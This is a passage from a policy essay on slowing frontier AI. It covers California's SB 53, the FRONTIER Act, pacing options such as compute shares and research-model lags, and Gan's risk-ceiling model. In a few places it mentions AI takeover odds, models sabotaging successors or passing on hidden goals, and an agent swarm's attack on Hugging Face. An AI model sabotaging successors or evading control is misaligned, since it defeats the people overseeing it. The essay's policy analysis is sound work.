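SB 1047's penalties were much larger than SB 53's. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power to train, a first violation of SB 1047 that caused serious harm could have brought a $100 million penalty. Under SB 53, the maximum fine is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to the heaviest duties, and a far smaller share for the leading companies.

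Winter and Bullock use SB 1047 to show how quickly a number in a statute can go out of date. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time. DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on, far below the bill's $100 million threshold. An agency could have changed the number quickly, but that flexibility would have created uncertainty for companies, and legislators had probably fixed the number in the bill to reassure startups. SB 53 offers a compromise by requiring a state department to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether legislators should update the definitions.

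SB 53 makes a company's own promises legally binding, which is an improvement over voluntary frameworks. A company can still change its framework, including its thresholds, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This requirement makes it harder to change a threshold secretly.

The best-documented test of SB 53 is an accusation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In February 2026 it said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models rated High for hacking. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Because SB 53 holds companies to the frameworks they write, a company can benefit from writing vaguely.

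The state laws also have gaps. Fist and colleagues point out that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The public knows about it because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

### Federal bills and the fight over state laws

Congress has not replaced these laws, but Republicans have repeatedly tried to override, or "preempt", them. In mid-2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision whose early versions would have stopped states from enforcing almost any AI law for ten years. By November, Republican lawmakers were promoting similar language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

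President Trump then tried to restrict state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws.

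A lawsuit can influence a law before any court rules on it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law, and in May the state replaced it with a weaker one based mainly on notices to consumers. But Colorado had already postponed the original law because of its own doubts, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change.

The main House bill began in June as a draft of the Great American AI Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would have given CAISI, the federal testing body, $100 million a year and overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Transformer reported that many AI safety groups opposed it, while some senior Republicans thought the override was too narrow. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington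 Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Policy analyst Anton Leicht thought the trade might be worthwhile, because the country urgently needs federal institutions and waiting for a better bill would use up time.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill divides developers into three levels, and each higher level adds duties to those of the level below.

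| Level | Who is covered | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any developer that trains a model with over 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an outside audit every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Hire a licensed outside body to judge continuously whether its precautions are adequate |

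Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting 100 days could cost as much as the SB 1047 example. Because the two higher levels depend on revenue as well as spending, a research company with no sales could spend billions of dollars and still avoid the heavier duties.

The bill also supplies the authority that radical optionality lacks. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only on a fresh finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

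This would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, officials would have found it harder to improvise the shutdown of Anthropic's models. They could still have given another reason, such as espionage, and used export controls.

One part of the bill allows change in the wrong direction. A new Commerce official could raise the thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If the compute threshold became outdated, as Dean Ball expects, the official would have to wait for Congress to lower it.

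The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Congress has not passed it, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again after the new Congress meets in January 2027, with Democrats in control of the House. In November, Trahan proposed changing the override so that states could keep any law that protects people more than the federal one does. Someone would have to decide which laws qualify. For example, they might have to judge a state law that requires faster incident reports but exempts more companies.

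Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models, subject to appeal in court. This bill, too, would override state laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that the negotiators still disagreed about who would run the tests and had published no text.

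Winter and Bullock sensibly suggest that Congress first decide how to regulate a particular problem and then override only the state laws on that problem. Past Congresses did this with other new technologies. The FRONTIER Act broadly follows this order, while the 2025 moratorium would have removed the state laws without replacing them.

### The 23 recommendations

Shortly after the July letter, the Institute for Progress proposed 23 ways to prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. It calls them "low-regret" because each is meant to pass five tests. Each should target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and cost little or bring clear benefits even if the danger never appears. Each should also avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, and avoid creating an agency that could easily be misused.

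| Goal | Number | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Companies share data on how far they have automated research; Congress requires risk policies and incident reports |
| State capacity | 3 | A larger CAISI, clearer roles for agencies, better intelligence on foreign AI |
| Risk management | 1 | Guidelines on when automated research becomes too dangerous, and what to do then |
| Verification | 6 | Technology that lets rivals check how each other's AI chips are used |
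| Resilience | 2 | Stronger defenses against hacking and engineered diseases |
| Competition with China | 7 | Tighter export controls, protection against theft, more electricity and data centers |
| Diplomacy | 2 | Shared guidelines with China and other countries |

The proposal for CAISI is the most concrete. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give it at least $84 million a year, and the institute has previously recommended a staff of 184. Britain funds its equivalent at roughly ten times CAISI's level, according to Winter and Bullock. CAISI employees would work inside the leading companies to see unreleased models and major projects, and CAISI could communicate directly with a senior official in the White House or cabinet.

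CAISI would learn far more this way than from written reports. But it would also contract with the companies to support their safety research, for example by subsidizing computing power. An agency that works so closely with companies may find it hard to criticize them. Nor would more money protect CAISI from political turmoil like that of 2026.

CAISI would then write guidelines that set the thresholds for moving resources out of automated research. One proposed example is an AI that finds a practical way to break widely used encryption. The danger would already have arrived by then, so a useful threshold would have to be set at an earlier sign of that ability. The guidelines would also be voluntary, so nobody would have to move resources when a threshold was crossed.

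The institute suggests testing verification through a contest in which companies and national AI institutes each get a small cluster of chips and sign mock agreements about how to use it. Teams could win prizes by breaking an agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. Barely 50 people in the world work on verification technology, by some optimistic counts. A contest would be a cheap way to find out whether a real agreement could be enforced. It wouldn't reveal data centers that a country had hidden, and the institute would leave finding those to intelligence agencies.

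The China proposals are harder to reconcile with pacing. Fist and colleagues estimate that American models are about eight months ahead of Chinese ones and think the lead could grow to more than two years. They say that tighter export controls would add "several months", and that stopping Chinese companies from training on American models' answers could add about seven. Those seven months would bring the lead to about 15, so export controls and other measures would have to add at least nine more to take it past two years.

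A longer lead could make pacing easier. A country that is two years ahead can pause for a year and still be ahead, whereas an eight-month lead would be gone before the pause ended. A longer lead could also give American negotiators more influence and defenders more time to prepare.

But a lead over China doesn't stop American companies from racing each other. In Li Gan's model, three companies race dangerously even without a foreign rival. The proposals for more electricity and data centers would give American companies more computing power, and chips that no longer went to China would be available to them. China may also be less willing to agree on limits with a country that is trying to hold it back. The 23 recommendations include no binding way to slow American developers. If Congress adopted only the China measures, which have support in both parties, they would probably speed up frontier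 AI.

### Expiry dates and outside auditors

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. It is meant to make them reconsider a rule they would otherwise leave alone. Sunset clauses have had mixed results in the United States.

The 1992 law that let the Food and Drug Administration charge fees for faster drug reviews expires every five years. Congress has renewed it each time, usually with new deadlines and funding, because both the agency and the drug companies would suffer if it lapsed. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. The 1994 ban on assault weapons expired after ten years because its opponents only had to block a renewal. A law that protected companies that shared information about cyberattacks had wide support, but it lapsed in September 2025 for six weeks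 during a budget dispute.

Whether a rule survives its expiry date depends on its political support at the time, which is a poor guide to how well the rule works. Expiry dates are more useful when paired with a serious review. In Texas, for example, a permanent commission studies each state agency before its expiry date, usually every 12 years. Since 1977, the legislature has abolished about 40 agencies and merged others.

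Twelve years is far too long for AI, but if a sunset is very short, companies may wait for the rule to expire instead of investing in compliance. Short limits suit emergency orders, such as the 90-day ones in the FRONTIER Act. Rules on audits and testing need longer limits, since people must build organizations to do that work.

Outside auditors could keep standards up to date without a new law. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification of AI, argues that nobody can write perfect rules that never need changing. He prefers a law that sets only the goal and lets competing verifiers improve their methods.

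Auditors may try to please the companies that hire them. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors chosen by the factories regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license the verifiers and Congress's audit office would report on their independence every year, but each developer would still hire its own verifier.

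## Ways to slow frontier AI, and what each would cost

Auditors can enforce a slowdown only if a rule gives them something definite to check. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four options for a US rule. The government could pause work on stronger models, reduce the share of compute used for that work, bar the use of the newest models in it, or cap the risk that each company creates. The group spent about a week on the proposals and calls them tentative. It would start with the simplest and move on to harder ones, using either the compute limit or the restriction on new models, but not both.

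### A temporary pause

A pause would stop companies from improving their most capable models, including models they haven't released. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers, which would leave no chips for training. Auditing would be easy because any training run would break the rule. Customers would keep their current services and lose only the improvements.

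Companies could still prepare for the end of the pause by generating and storing training data and by finding more efficient ways to run existing models. A strict pause would also stop any safety research that needs compute. If safety research were exempt, auditors would have to distinguish it from capabilities research. The AI Futures Project therefore treats a pause as a stopgap.

Pausing one activity achieves little if the rest of the research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that delaying a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training) by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

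Some people fear a pause would never end. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this hard to believe, because a society that had given up something so valuable would hardly forget it. The history of nuclear power suggests she is too confident. New American projects stalled for decades after Three Mile Island, although rising costs were also a major cause.

### Minimum shares of compute

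Under the second option, a company would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. This would be a drastic change. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an illustrative company that uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research and 19 percent to serve customers.

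The publication requirement exists because a regulator can't reliably tell safety research from capability research, and many projects are both. If a company used its safety compute to improve its models, it would pay for all the work and then have to share the results with every competitor. Auditors would mostly need to check that the company had published its code and findings.

Requiring publication also has a drawback, because companies would keep their best methods out of any experiment whose code they had to release. The safety work might then involve systems unlike the ones that matter. The AI Futures Project would start with a 5 percent minimum, let auditors approve exceptions for code that reveals a model's design, and raise the minimum once the arrangement was producing useful safety work.

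Leicht (2026) warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that limits on inputs such as compute are easy to game. A company could sell its service to an outside firm, have that firm generate training data with it, and buy the data back. It could also train on its customers' conversations. The August proposal would ban both, and auditors would have to look for violations.

A limit set as a fixed share of compute also loosens as companies buy more chips. If a company's compute doubles every six months, 5 percent of it after 18 months equals 40 percent of what the company had at the start. A regulator that wanted to hold the pace steady would have to keep lowering the share or limit the amount of compute instead.

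Larsen and Dean, who also write for the AI Futures Project, developed this option further in November. Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. Capability work could take up no more than 15 percent. They estimate that this cap, starting in January 2027, would delay runaway AI progress by about a year. Somebody has to classify each job, so their version requires the judgment that the publication rule was meant to avoid. They would count anything that helps capabilities as capability work, even if it also helps safety.

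### A lag on the models used for research

Under the third option, only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could do AI research or help with it. Companies could sell newer models immediately, so the public could use them before the companies' own researchers could use them for AI research. A model that tried to sabotage its successor, or to give it the same hidden goals, would also be nine months behind the best available model in capability.

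The more AI speeds up research, the more this rule slows it. If AI turns out not to help much, companies lose little by waiting to use their newest models. Someone who doubts that runaway progress is possible can therefore accept the lag more easily than a limit on compute.

Auditors would have to examine what a company's models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. An engineer who asks a new model to fix a slow database may or may not be doing AI research. Companies would reasonably want exceptions for testing and safety work, and each exception would give them another way around the rule.

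A short waiting period would delay AI progress only briefly. Amodei proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Those estimates assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day wait, which would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company continued it.

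### A cap on assessed risk

The fourth option limits the danger directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an existential catastrophe. The company would have to keep that chance below a limit, such as 1 percent a month, by slowing down or working more safely.

Limiting each company's risk of causing a catastrophe to 1 percent a month would still allow a high total risk. Three companies that each ran that risk for 30 months would together have about a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The AI Futures Project calls the limit "enormously high" and points out that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It uses the limit anyway because it thinks full speed would be worse. In its example, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75 percent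 at full speed and about 40 percent under the limit.

In August the group considered safety-case-based pacing the best option if a government could carry it out well. By the end of November one of its writers, Westover, was arguing against using anything like it yet. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) says that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe. Assessors would have to rely on disputed judgments while companies pressed them to approve, and dangerous work could continue with official approval. Westover compares the approach to driving toward a cliff and braking only at the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than the driver thinks.

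Part of this criticism applies to a narrower rule than the one proposed in August. Westover objects that a ban on dangerous releases does nothing about spies who steal an unreleased model, but the assessors in the August proposal would look at all of a company's operations. Both versions need a reliable way to assess risk, and none exists yet. Until researchers work out how to measure risk, Westover would prefer a six-month lag, a limit on research compute, or both.

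### Li Gan's model of a ceiling and a deadline

A government that slows AI will want to promise that the danger will stay below some level and that the delay won't be long enough for a rival to take the lead. Li Gan, the economist who modelled companies racing to develop AI, asks in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* when a government can keep both promises. The paper's model starts when AI can do all of a company's programming and ends when AI is better than top human experts at nearly everything.

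A company divides its compute into three shares, so that x + s + i = 1. The danger at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F)Ḟ] × e^(−S)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Gan's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| x, s, i | Shares of compute for capability research, safety research and customers | 50%, 5% and 45% at full speed |
| F | Capability of the best model | Rises from 0 to 1 |
| Ḟ | Speed at which capability rises | 28 times as fast at the end as at the start, at full speed |
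| λ | Hazard rate: the chance of catastrophe per month, if none has happened yet | Reaches 1.20 at full speed |
| h(F) | Danger per month of running a model of capability F, before any safety knowledge | 2.82 for the final model |
| k(F) | Danger from each gain in capability, before any safety knowledge | Adds as much as h(F) at full speed |
| S | Stock of safety knowledge | Starts at 0; each extra 0.69 halves the hazard |
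| c | Ceiling on λ | 0.0492, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies |
| T₀ | Months from start to finish at full speed | 18 |
| L | Longest delay allowed for any level of capability | 12 months |
| a | Productivity of safety research, relative to Gan's assumption | 1 if the assumption is right |

A hazard rate can be above 1 because it is a frequency, not a probability. At 2.82 a month, a catastrophe would happen after about 11 days on average.

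The company needs enough safety knowledge to cut the final model's hazard from 2.82 to the ceiling of 0.0492. That is a 57-fold reduction, or about 5.8 halvings, so S must reach at least ln(h(1)/c) = 4.05.

How long this takes depends on how quickly the company learns. Gan assumes that with 5 percent of compute in safety research, each month of work removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Putting all the compute into safety research multiplies the share by 20 but the speed of learning by only 2.74, because half of the original learning needs no special compute and the other half grows with the square root of the share. At that speed, S rises by 0.236 a month, one halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole reduction takes 17.2 months.

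The company has 30 months, made up of the 18 it would take at full speed and the 12 of permitted delay. Both promises are therefore impossible to keep unless

a ≥ ln(h(1)/c) / [0.236 × (T₀ + L)] = 17.2 / 30 = 0.57

If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can meet both this ceiling and this deadline.

Passing that test isn't enough, because a company that spends all its compute on safety never builds the final model. Gan's solution is for the company to spend 12 months doing only safety research on its existing model, and develop the final one later. Its stock of compute quadruples meanwhile, so an eighth of the new stock is enough for as much capability research as half of the old one. The company then follows its original development path exactly a year late and puts the other seven eighths into safety research. This works if safety research is at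 least 0.69 times as productive as assumed.

| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it works | Chance of catastrophe | Services lost over five years | Services lost over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling | 75% | None | None |
| 12 months of safety research, then all spare compute to safety | 0.69 | 8% at productivity 0.69; 2% at 1 | 13% | All |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 21% to capability, 40% to safety and 39% to customers | 1 | 8% | 4.1% | About half |

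The main result is the fall from 75 to 8 percent, in exchange for 13 percent of the value of five years of services. The loss is only 13 percent because later services, with better models and far more compute, are worth much more. It would feel larger, because customers would get nothing for the first 30 months. A company with no paying customers for that long would need outside funding.

If the government had good evidence that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, it could choose the cheaper policy in the last row. Better measurement of that productivity would therefore be valuable even if it didn't make any model safer.

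### How far to trust the numbers

Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research. Gan took his main inputs from the AI Futures Project's example, as he did in his model of racing companies. He estimated productivity by treating the example's risk cap as a 12-month pause and calculating how fast safety research would have to progress to cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. His 0.57 is therefore a fraction of a figure based on one group's guess. It shows how the promises depend on each other but doesn't measure how likely a government is to keep them.

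Other people think the danger is much lower. Gan mentions a forecasting group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. His 0.57 stays the same at these lower risks, but only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. Someone who put the full-speed risk at 5 percent and kept the original ceiling would need the final hazard to fall only by about half, which would take about three months at top speed.

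The model also assumes that lessons from today's systems will still help keep much stronger ones safe. If half of those lessons stopped being useful as systems advanced, a year of learning would not be enough, even at the productivity Gan assumes.

### The four options if safety research disappoints

If safety research is less productive than assumed, rules that fix shares of compute leave release dates unchanged, but the models are more dangerous. Rules that cap risk make companies wait longer instead. In Gan's scenario, the cap delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

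Gan also tried each kind of rule under ten different assumptions about how safety research works.

| Rule | Change in the chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed |
|---|---|
| Pause, with the freed research compute going to safety | 21 to 68 points lower |
| Minimum compute shares | 15 to 71 points lower |
| Lag on models used for research | Between 36 points lower and 12 points higher |
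| Cap on risk | Between 74 points lower and 24 points higher |

The lag and the cap can increase the risk because they slow development mostly near the end, so a company spends extra months running its most dangerous models. Those months help only if the company learns enough during them. If safety research achieved nothing, the lag would add about 17 points to the risk, and the minimum shares would add about 5.

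The AI Futures Project has the opposite preference. It considers it a drawback of fixed shares that they slow the early stages most, and it wants most of the extra time late, when more capable AI systems could help with safety work. In Gan's model, a late delay is also worth more if safety research becomes much more productive as AI improves, but his standard scenario assumes that it doesn't. Researchers could test this assumption by measuring how much each new generation of models improves their ability to find and fix dangerous behavior.

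### What a slowdown would do to the lead over China

The most common objection to slowing American companies is that China would overtake them, and the world would then get the same dangerous technology from an authoritarian government, perhaps with fewer precautions. Amodei gives this as one of his reasons for rejecting a pause.

The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. If the American companies stopped completely, it thinks China would take about a year to catch up, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on American models' answers and using methods that Americans discovered. If the lead is six months, the middle of the range, China would be progressing at about half speed, and a six-month American pause would use up about half of the lead.

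In Gan's model, with the same ceiling, the minimum productivity required of safety research also depends on the length of the lead, as follows.

| Delay before a rival catches up | Months available | Lowest productivity that could work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0.96 |
| 6 months | 24 | 0.72 |
| 12 months | 30 | 0.57 |
| 24 months | 42 | 0.41 |

Supporters of pacing argue that a slowdown is reversible, so American companies could speed up again if China came close. For this to work, the U.S. government would have to know how close China was, even though a Chinese company might hide its best models, and then act quickly. If the slowdown reduced the American lead, the United States would also have less room for another slowdown later.

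A stronger reply is that racing may not preserve the lead either. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from able to keep out government hackers, so China might get a superhuman model soon after an American company built one. If the companies slowed down and used the time to improve their security, they could have a larger lead when it mattered most. That depends on their improving security, which a rule that limits only compute wouldn't require.

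China might also decide to slow down, since it too has reasons to fear losing control of AI, but its foreign ministry said in September that it had no plans to do so. Westover argues that a company that makes a real sacrifice now is more believable than one that promises to stop later, which could make an agreement easier. That is plausible, but no large American company has yet made a big enough sacrifice to test it.

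Leicht thinks the China objection is losing force in Washington and that Congress or the president may soon be willing to restrain AI with or without a deal. This political forecast doesn't show that the objection is wrong.

The hardest problem is that a year may be too short. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and that only an international agreement could provide that much time. Larsen and Dean say the year gained from their own proposal would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. These writers see a domestic slowdown mainly as a way to gain time to negotiate. If there is no agreement, Lifland wants American companies to go as slowly as they can without losing to China.

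Some safety gains require no delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a company that moves compute from serving customers to safety research, without reducing compute for capability research. Every new model still arrives on schedule, so a rival gains nothing. If customers gave up 11.5 percent of their services during the 18 months, with most of the extra safety work done early, the risk would fall from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if it started lower. These results depend on the same guesses as before, but the China objection doesn't apply to them.

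### Starting now or waiting for automated coding

The AI Futures Project is confident that strong pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate coding. It defines this as the point at which a company would rather fire all its software engineers than stop using AI. The forecasters' median dates for reaching that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some of them think strong limits today would clearly be good, while others expect such limits to make little difference or help slightly. All of them want moderate trials immediately.

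Limits imposed before AI automates coding mostly lengthen the period before that milestone and do less to lengthen the more dangerous period after it. They could also use up part of the lead over China while the risk is still fairly low. But a plan to impose limits later might never be carried out. A later government could drop it, or experts could still be arguing over whether AI had reached the milestone when companies passed the next one.

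Gan's results favor slowing down soon after coding is automated. In his standard scenario, an extra month of safety research at the start removes about 8 percent of the total hazard, but by month 16 an extra month does more harm than good. Even if stronger models made safety research three times as productive and half of the early lessons faded, a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 30 percent. Waiting until the ninth month would cut it to 27 percent, so starting too early would add little risk. But his model begins when coding is automated, so it can't be used to judge whether to act before then.

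Some people think the danger is already too great to wait. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta demanding that they stop development, according to Mowshowitz's post *The Pacing of the Frontier*. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that even a single company would be right to stop on its own, because each company that stops makes it easier for the others to stop. Mowshowitz wasn't yet convinced, but said he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

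A more practical reason to begin is that rules take time to write. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order a slowdown today with almost no preparation, but a commenter on its blog doubts that the government has the authority. The obvious law to use is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry in an emergency. But the act is meant to increase production, and courts might not let officials use it to restrict data centers. The commenter notes that even with clear authority, a federal rule usually takes 12 to 24 months to write, and a judge could then suspend it. If the dangerous period lasts 18 months, a rule begun when it starts might not be ready before it ends.

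The June shutdown of Anthropic's models shows that officials can act in hours if they stretch an existing law, though the result was crude. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who suggests a middle course using another part of the Defense Production Act. That part allows companies to make voluntary agreements with some protection from antitrust law, which otherwise discourages competitors from agreeing to slow down together. Companies could use it to set up shared inspections and coordinate delays without waiting for Congress.

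Trials would also take time, and they have few drawbacks. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a rule that 5 to 20 percent of compute go to published safety research, partly because nobody yet knows how much a company can keep secret before the rule stops working. If a government waited until coding was automated, it would have to learn this during the months when mistakes were most dangerous.

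### Redirecting resources

The Institute for Progress would rather change what AI companies work on than slow them down. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the government start preparing now but intervene only if automated research crosses a danger threshold set in advance. The government would then encourage companies to move staff and compute from the riskiest research to safety work, stronger defenses and applications of AI. Companies might, for example, repair flaws in widely used software or build tools like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

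The paper argues that this needn't slow innovation as a whole. Existing models could do much more good if companies worked harder to apply them. The most capable models could also keep improving faster than they do today, as long as a jump like the one to Claude Mythos didn't happen every day. Dean Ball similarly says the slowdown he supports is temporary and would still leave progress faster than it is now.

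In practice, redirecting would move chips to much the same places as the minimum compute shares would. Unlike the AI Futures Project's proposal, it would wait for a threshold and rely on incentives rather than a legal minimum. Less would therefore be lost if the danger never appears, and people who dislike regulation could support it more easily. Leicht notes that Mark Zuckerberg has talked about moving some of Meta's compute from research to customers, and that the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, has made a similar argument.

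The incentives may be too weak. Companies would be giving up their best chance of winning the race just when they seemed closest to winning, and the plan doesn't say how large a subsidy would make up for that. More customers would also bring in more revenue, which companies could spend on chips for the next round of research. And spreading powerful models faster would give criminals better tools, so defenses would need to be in place before some of the new applications.

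Redirecting also depends on whether companies can put research chips to other uses. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" in a 2026 filing quoted by Gan, which suggests that it could. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that some of its leased or specialized equipment might suit it poorly if its needs changed. If customers can use the freed chips, a company can earn money from them while it waits. Otherwise, expensive equipment would sit idle, and companies would have much more reason to resist redirecting.

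## How Coefficient Giving funds both progress and safety

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds much of the world's AI safety work. It also helped start the Institute for Progress, a think tank that would rather redirect AI research than slow it. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress* (2021) records a $2.2 million grant to the new organization. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving hired the institute's co-founder, Caleb Watney, to oversee both its US AI policy work and its fund for economic growth.

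Coefficient Giving recommends grants for donors to make. Its main partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the organization directed more than $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. The money went to causes including malaria, farm animals, housing and AI. The organization funds both efforts to speed up innovation and efforts to guard against dangerous innovation, so its staff have had to explain how the two fit together.

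### From doubt to a list of rules

Coefficient Giving began supporting AI safety in 2015 and worried about bad regulation from the start. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that publicity about the dangers could lead to inaccurate news coverage, and then to "premature and/or counterproductive regulation".

Luke Muehlhauser, who led the grants on AI governance, described a more basic problem, which he called "sign uncertainty", in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020). He couldn't tell whether reaching a goal would do good or harm. For example, he didn't know whether tighter rules in the United States and Europe would make a catastrophe less likely, or more likely by favoring development in countries with lower safety standards. He was equally unsure about speeding AI up, which might make politics less hostile through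 faster growth but would leave less time to prepare.

Uncertainty about whether a grant will do good or harm can make it much less attractive. In Muehlhauser's example, a $1 million grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60 percent chance of achieving nothing. The expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 per unit. If the grant instead has a 30 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 30 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 10 units, at $100,000 per unit. A funder can probably find a better use for the money.

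Muehlhauser's team therefore paid mostly for research, training and advice. It gave grants to academic centers that study AI policy, to young people starting careers in the field, and to the Wilson Center, which ran seminars on AI for congressional staff. To show what such work can achieve, he cited a study of Soviet nuclear weapons that the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations supported in 1991. The study helped persuade Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar to write a law under which the United States helped dismantle more than 7,600 warheads. Those foundations had an easier choice, though, because almost everyone agreed that fewer unguarded warheads would be better.

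By April 2023, Muehlhauser was ready to suggest rules. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, he wrote that the United States "generally over-regulates" and that most people underrate the benefits of rapid innovation. But he thought "ambitious and thoughtful regulation" of AI was justified because half of the AI experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Worried experts may have been more likely to answer, so the figure may overstate how common that view is.

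His list was much stricter than the state laws that followed. The government would control exports of the most capable models, track advanced chips and require security features on them, and license large computing clusters and the development of frontier models. Developers would have to protect their models from theft, let an independent auditor take part in safety tests, and report certain accidents. The law would make clearer when they were liable for harm. His other ideas were public money for safety research and defensive security research, an antitrust exemption for companies that cooperate on safety, and a way to shut down large clusters quickly.

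Muehlhauser presented these as personal guesses that had not had enough scrutiny and could do more harm than good. In a footnote, he said he had left out rules that would only slow AI because he thought it mattered more to create the ability to slow it later, during the most dangerous period, than to slow it immediately. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for much the same thing three years later.

The economist Tyler Cowen opposed parts of the list when he reprinted it in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023). He thought the chip proposal would lead to total surveillance of computing and drive activity underground, and he complained that nobody had modeled the fears behind it. Economists have modeled them since, mostly with invented numbers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried a crude version of Muehlhauser's first idea when it used export controls against Anthropic's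 models. Muehlhauser had proposed a threshold for every developer, whereas the officials singled out one company.

### The 2025 argument

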